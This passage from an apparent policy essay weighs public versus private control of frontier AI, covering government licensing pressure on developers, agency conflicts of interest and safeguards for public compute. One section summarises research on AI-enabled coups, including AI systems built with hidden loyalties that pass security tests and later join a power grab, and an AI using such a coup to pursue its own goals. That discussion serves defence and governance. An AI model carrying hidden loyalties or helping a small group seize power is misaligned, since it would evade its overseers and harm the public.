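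Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department. The administration's later treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against this, because officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

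The arrangement can be dangerous even if officials don't want revenge. The James Madison Institute, a market-liberal think tank, argues that an administration can extract concessions whenever it can keep a developer from earning revenue from a new model. Officials might ask for better safeguards this year and friendlier answers about the president next year. The change would be easier to notice if the rules were public, but the administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary scheme in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

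### Agencies with more than one job

Several of the agencies involved have other duties that could affect their judgement.

| Body | Oversight role | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models the June order covers | Hacks foreign computers and belongs to a department that buys AI |
| US Commerce Department | Controls exports and tests models through CAISI | Promotes American exports |
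| Britain's technology department | Houses AISI | Pays for the public supercomputers and promotes British AI companies |

The NSA has the most serious conflict. It protects American government systems and breaks other countries' codes, and a model that finds weaknesses in software or cryptography is useful for both. Its reported request in December that Anthropic and OpenAI pause their cryptography research could have been meant to give everyone time to repair the weaknesses, or to keep them available for spying. The agency once kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use. Hackers later leaked the tool that exploited it, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations. A separate body with no spying role should probably decide how long such findings stay secret.

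Under public ownership, the government would be an owner as well as a customer, regulator and spy. Suppose the Commerce Department ran a national AI laboratory and CAISI found that its new model was unsafe. The department would have to delay its own project, embarrass its own secretary and perhaps explain to Congress why it had spent $5 billion. If a private developer had built the model, most of these consequences would fall outside the department.

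A private owner also has a reason to object to government actions. Anthropic made the June order public the day it arrived, and had already sued over the Defense Department's sanctions. The director of a government laboratory could resign in protest, but couldn't easily take the president to court to keep a model's safeguards. This is a disadvantage of public ownership, although private ownership didn't stop the government from getting its way for 18 days in June.

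### How a few people could seize power

Private companies may not be a safe place for this power either. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove an old protection against tyranny, the need for many people's help to seize power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 50 helpers has an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI replaces 45 of them, that chance rises to 77%.

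They describe three ways a small group could use AI that is more broadly capable than people. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. The people who build AI could give it hidden loyalties. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. A few insiders could keep AI's best abilities in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design to themselves until nobody could stop them. The table applies these dangers to a single dominant developer, either private or state-owned.

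| Danger | Private monopoly | State-owned monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | The company has no army, but may supply the government's | The head of state already commands the army |
| Hidden loyalties | Executives could order them, and state testers might find them | Officials could order them, and the testers may report to the same leader |
| Exclusive abilities | Inspectors can demand access if the law allows it | Secrecy laws can keep out the press, most legislators and many judges |

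On this comparison, the state monopoly looks more dangerous when a country's leader is the threat, because one person could control the AI, the army and the inspectors. The private monopoly looks worse if the state is too weak or too dependent on the company to inspect it. Voters also have no say in who runs OpenAI, whereas they can remove a president.

A reader's comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that such a coup would make it easier for the AI to take control. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the work, and they couldn't easily ask other people to check on it, because those people might expose them. If that is right, protections against a human coup also protect against an AI pursuing its own goals.

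Davidson and his colleagues recommend firm rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems among several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These recommendations give antimonopoly scholars a safety argument that their own work mostly lacks, but they are hard to reconcile with the race models, most of which suggest that fewer developers would be safer. A common safety rule for several developers would avoid the worst of both problems, because it would slow the race without putting one organisation in charge.

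Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to exist alongside private AI, but they would prefer public employees to be the first to encounter a dangerously capable system. They expect that to happen in a closed, classified facility, and they rely on political appointees, Congress and the press to hold those employees to account. A classified facility may help contain a dangerous model, but it would also keep out reporters and most of Congress. The political appointees would answer to the president, who may be the one who needs to be restrained. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the American government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected people's data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI.

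The risk that a public project will concentrate state power depends heavily on its size. Isambard is far too small to give a British prime minister exclusive control of a frontier model, so it can help independent researchers without adding much to that risk. A state laboratory with a model six months ahead of every company's would pose a much greater risk.

### Making public control safer

Governments can divide control over public AI in several ways, each with its own weakness.

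| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| University management | Ordering staff to run or stop a particular project | Threaten the university's funding |
| Consortium of several states | Use by one leader for private ends | Seize machines on its own territory |
| Court review | Arbitrary orders and punishment of critics | Plead national security, or act faster than the court |
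| Published allocation rules | Secret favours and quiet cuts to safety research | Exempt classified projects |
| Separate operator and regulator | Approving one's own unsafe model | Appoint allies to run both |

University management works reasonably well for a research cluster. University staff don't answer directly to a minister, and academics are used to publishing results their funders dislike. But universities don't necessarily decide who gets the compute. The University of Bristol runs Isambard, but the government pays for it and has used calls for projects to set national priorities. California's law divides appointments to CalCompute's planning consortium between the executive and the legislature, but the consortium will dissolve before the cluster starts operating.

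A consortium of states gives more protection against one bad leader. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote on the governing council. An AI laboratory with five member states could require four votes for any project above a certain size, and a simple majority to stop one. No leader could then start a large secret project alone, or protect a dangerous one with a veto. The country that hosts the machines could still send police to seize them, so the members should put them in more than one country and keep no complete copy of the weights under one state's control. These precautions would make training slower and more expensive.

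Courts have restrained the American government once, when a judge in California ruled that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The judge first ruled for the company on March 26, about three weeks after the Defense Department's formal designation. Even a ruling that fast would have come too late for the export controls on Claude, which lasted 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Congress could let officials withdraw a model at once but require them to give a judge written evidence within, say, seven days. Similarly, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to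 Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Publishing the allocation rules for public compute is the least expensive safeguard. A government could reserve a fixed share for safety research and list every project that gets more than 100,000 chip-hours. If Isambard provided 38 million chip-hours in a year and the listed projects used 20 million, Parliament could ask about the other 18 million. Some defence projects would have to stay off the list, but the operator could publish their combined hours, and a small committee with security clearance could examine the projects.

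Separating the operator from the regulator matters most once a government builds powerful models of its own. The United States learned this with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics complained that promotion usually won. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator would similarly need its own budget, its own testers and a leader whom the president couldn't dismiss at will. (American courts have recently been less willing to protect such officials from dismissal, so Congress may not be able to guarantee the last of these.)

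It would also need the power to stop a government project. Representative Jayapal's charter framework would let federal inspectors shut down a company's AI by direct order, and a public laboratory should face the same inspectors. They would offer little protection if the president could overrule them in secret. Requiring that leaders of both parties in Congress be told of any such decision within a day would make it harder to hide, even when the reasons had to stay classified.
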